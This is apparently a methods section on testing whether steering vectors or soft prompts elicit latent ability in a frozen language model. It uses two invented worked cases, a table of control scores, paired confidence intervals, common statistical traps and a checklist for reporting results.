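An evaluator has to weigh several imperfect controls together, and two invented cases illustrate how. In both, a frozen model gets 40% of 1,000 four-option questions right, and an intervention raises this to 62%. The intervention is a steering vector in case A and a soft prompt of twenty vectors in case B.

In each case, the evaluator fitted the intervention to 1,000 other questions on the same topics and chose its settings on separate development questions. They also have 500 test questions on ten topics that the fitting data doesn't cover. These are the scores, in percent:

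| Control | Case A, steering vector | Case B, soft prompt | Source of gain it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format prompt | 47 | 47 | Answer format |
| Twenty random directions | 40 on average, 42 at best | not run | Any disturbance of that size |
| Shuffled labels | 41 | 98 on its own fitting questions | A: gains that don't need correct answers; B: capacity to memorise |
| Classifier fitted to the data alone | 33 | 51 | Patterns in the fitting data |
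| Random-weight model | 28 | 38 | Patterns a network can learn without pretraining |
| Unseen topics, with the intervention | 55 | 48 | Anything tied to the fitted topics |
| Unseen topics, with the format prompt | 47 | 47 | Baseline for the row above |

### Case A: the steering vector

The format prompt, a few worked examples showing how to lay out an answer, accounts for 7 of the 22 points. The model presumably already had the ability behind those points, because a few examples are very unlikely to have taught it the subjects. But the 7 points are not evidence that the vector elicited anything, since a prompt was enough to get them.

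Random directions add two points at most, so the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance. The shuffled-label vector adds one point, so the gain depends on which answers the evaluator marked as correct. But shuffling swaps the answers in half of the contrasting pairs, which also cancels any preference for a common letter, so this control doesn't rule out such a preference. The classifier is a better check because it can learn common letters and simple word patterns, and it scores only 8 points above guessing. The random-weight model scores 3 points above guessing, which is weak evidence because one fixed vector could probably do little for such a network, whatever caused the real gain.

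To put an interval around the net gain, the evaluator needs the result on each question as well as the totals. For question $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the steered model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $f_i$ be the same for the frozen model and $c_i$ for the control, and let $c_{0,i}$ be the control's own starting score:

$$d_i = (s_i - f_i) - (c_i - c_{0,i}), \qquad \text{net gain} = \bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(d)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

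The format prompt starts from the frozen model, so $f_i$ cancels and only $s_i - c_i$ is left. This is the paired comparison that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for two models on the same questions. Suppose the steered model is right on 210 questions that the format prompt gets wrong, and wrong on 60 that the format prompt gets right. With these counts as $b$ and $c$, the standard error is

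$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{270 - 22.5}}{1000} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The net gain over the format prompt is therefore 15 points, with a 95% interval of 11.9 to 18.1. The interval's width depends on how many answers flip as well as on the gap. *Decision Models* (2026) reports a real comparison of two systems on 1,000 cases, in which 175 answers flipped one way and 18 the other. The gap was 15.7 points, with a narrower interval of 13.3 to 18.0.

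The classifier is the strongest control by one point. It has no score before fitting, so we measure its gain from the guessing rate, $c_{0,i} = 0.25$. In the invented data, $d_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the net gain is 14 points, with an interval of 9.6 to 18.4.

Format and patterns may be separate effects, though, in which case subtracting both leaves 22 − 7 − 8 = 7 points. The result on unseen topics is similar, with the vector beating the format prompt by 8 points. With flips of 85 and 45, the interval is 3.6 to 12.4.

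That interval treats the 500 questions as independent, but they come from only ten topics, and the vector may help a lot on some topics and not at all on others. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, corrects for this by multiplying the variance by $1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}$, where $m$ is the number of questions per topic and ICC is the correlation of the differences within a topic. The highest ICC in Kotawala's nine comparisons of neighbouring leaderboard models was 0.036. With 50 questions per topic, that multiplies the variance by 2.8 and widens the interval to between 0.7 and 15.3. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because there are so few topics. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that intervals of this type usually understate the uncertainty badly when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

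Case A gives moderate evidence that about 8 of the 22 points come from elicited ability. Format explains another 7. The remaining 7 appear only on the fitted topics, and could come from patterns in the data or from knowledge that the vector brings out only there. The evidence for the 8 points is only moderate because the number of topics is small and the vector might have taught a general habit, such as comparing all four options, that works on any topic. More topics would help with the first problem, and a learning curve or an early checkpoint would help with the second.

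The verdict would be different if the shuffled-label vector had scored 59% instead of 41%, because the net gain would be 3 points. The flip counts for that comparison are missing, but Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on many tests the variance of the difference between two models is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. That gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of about 0 to 6. Most of the steering gain would then not depend on correct answers, as with Yuan and Vlachos's vector, and the evaluator should suspect a changed letter preference or a format effect.

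### Case B: the soft prompt

The format prompt again accounts for 7 points of the gain, leaving 15. An evaluator who ran only that control would reach the same conclusion about both cases.

The classifier scores 51% without any language model, 26 points above guessing, so patterns in the fitting data could account for the whole gain. The net gain is 22 − 26 = −4 points, with an interval of −8.1 to 0.1 in the invented data. The random-weight model gains 13 points over guessing, so a soft prompt can exploit some of these patterns even on an untrained network.

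The negative figure partly reflects overlap between the two gains, as with OptiPrompt, so it is more informative to look at which questions improved:

| Questions | Format prompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 510 that the classifier gets right | 49% | 77% |
| 490 that the classifier gets wrong | 45% | 46% |

Nearly all of the soft prompt's advantage is on questions whose answers can be predicted from the fitting data. On the other questions, it leads by 1 point, with an interval of −2.7 to 4.7. But as with the hard facts in LAMA, the patterns the prompt has learned may hide some elicited ability on these questions.

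The unseen topics don't have this problem, and the lead there is also 1 point. With flips of 60 and 55, the interval is −3.2 to 5.2 before any correction for topics.

The 98% shows that the soft prompt can memorise almost all of its fitting questions. Memorisation can't explain a gain on new questions unless some of them are near-copies of the fitting questions, which the evaluator should check for. The evaluator should also score the shuffled prompt on the test questions to find out what else it learned.

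The soft prompt provides no good evidence of latent ability beyond the 47% that the format prompt reaches. There is fairly strong evidence that most of the other 15 points were taught, because the results from the classifier, the split and the unseen topics all support that conclusion, but the evidence that the model has no further ability is weak.

Suppose the soft prompt had scored 58% on the unseen topics instead of 48%. It would then beat the format prompt by 11 points on topics where the fitting data should help little. If the classifier fell to about 25% on those topics, the verdict would change to moderate evidence that roughly 11 points came from elicited ability, though, as in case A, the soft prompt might have taught a general rule instead.

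### Four statistical traps

The first error is choosing the layer, strength or prompt by its score on the test questions. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes, calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the resulting bias in automated loops that keep whichever version of an instruction scores best. Measuring the gain on the same questions used for selection overstated it by 1.8 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the number of questions. Scoring only the first and last instructions on separate questions removed the bias.

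NAAIMES suggests using 2–5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If case A's 1,000 test questions had to be split among all three, about 250 would be left for the final score, and the interval around the 15 points would be twice as wide.

Chance is too low a baseline for the development score. On 100 four-option questions, the best of 50 random guessers would score about 35% on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends comparing the best of many prompts with this expected maximum, and not using the test set until a prompt beats it.

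The second trap is an unpaired comparison. On case A's unseen topics, the interval for the vector's score is 50.6 to 59.4, and the interval for the format prompt's is 42.6 to 51.4. These overlap, so an evaluator who compared them by eye might dismiss the difference. But the paired interval for the difference, before correcting for topics, is 3.6 to 12.4, which excludes zero. Across 40 comparisons of real models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

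Pairing the questions doesn't account for variation between fits. If soft prompts trained from five seeds had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, that variation would give their average a standard error of 1.3 points. Combined with the 1.6 points from the questions, the total standard error would be about 2.1 points.

Too few random draws are another problem. If $b$ of $m$ random directions do at least as well as the real vector, Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the correct p-value is

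$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

None of case A's twenty directions came near 62%, but the smallest p-value possible with twenty draws is 1/21, or about 0.048. With five draws the smallest is 1/6, or about 0.17, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 draws.

Finally, an evaluator might treat a gain that isn't statistically significant as no gain. Case B's interval on unseen topics reaches 5.2 points, a gain that could be dangerous in some subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. With a limit of 3 points, case B's whole interval would have to lie below 3, which would take about 2,200 questions instead of 500.

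An evaluator who tries 40 vectors and reports any that pass needs to correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction replaces 1.96 in the interval with about 3.2. An evaluator who claims that an intervention beats every control doesn't need to correct for the number of controls, because each extra control makes the claim harder to support.

### Running the cheap controls first

The cost of a control depends mostly on whether it needs new fitting. A sensible order is:

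1. Score the most common answer and a classifier fitted to the data, and look for near-copies between the fitting and test questions. This needs no language model.
2. Run the frozen model with the format prompt on both test sets.
3. Run the finished intervention on unseen topics, and again with the answer letters reassigned.
4. For a steering vector, run at least 20 random directions. In case A, this means 20,000 answers but no fitting.
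5. Fit the intervention to shuffled labels. This is cheap for a vector built from averages, because the evaluator can reuse the saved activations. If tuning a soft prompt took 50 fits, each shuffled version with a matched budget takes another 50.
6. Fit learning curves for the real task and a control task.
7. Repeat the fitting on a random-weight model or an early checkpoint, with a new search and several seeds.

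In case B, the first three steps are enough to reject the claim that the soft prompt elicited 22 points of ability. Neither these steps nor the later ones would be enough to conclude that the model has no hidden ability. The evaluator would do better to use the remaining compute on a different elicitation method. In case A, the first four steps leave much of the gain unexplained, so the controls that need more compute are worth running.

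### What a published claim needs

At a minimum, a paper that claims elicited ability should report the format prompt, the data-only classifier, a shuffled-label control with a matched budget, and scores on unseen topics for both the intervention and the format prompt. A steering result also needs a comparison with random directions. A random-weight model can be left out if it would almost certainly fail at the task.

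Readers can't judge the result without knowing how hard the evaluator searched, and papers often omit this. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* looked at 20 papers on learning from examples in a prompt. Three said that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those said how often it had used its validation set. The report should give:

- the claim, the planned controls and the smallest gain that would matter, all written down before the run
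- every baseline score, including the frozen model's under the same scoring program
- the number of seeds, shuffles and random directions, with the result of each
- the number of settings tried in each condition, and the questions used to choose between them
- the chosen layer, strength or prompt length
- the number of test questions and topics
- the paired difference from each control, with its interval and both flip counts
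- the answer to every question in every condition, so that others can run comparisons the evaluator didn't think of
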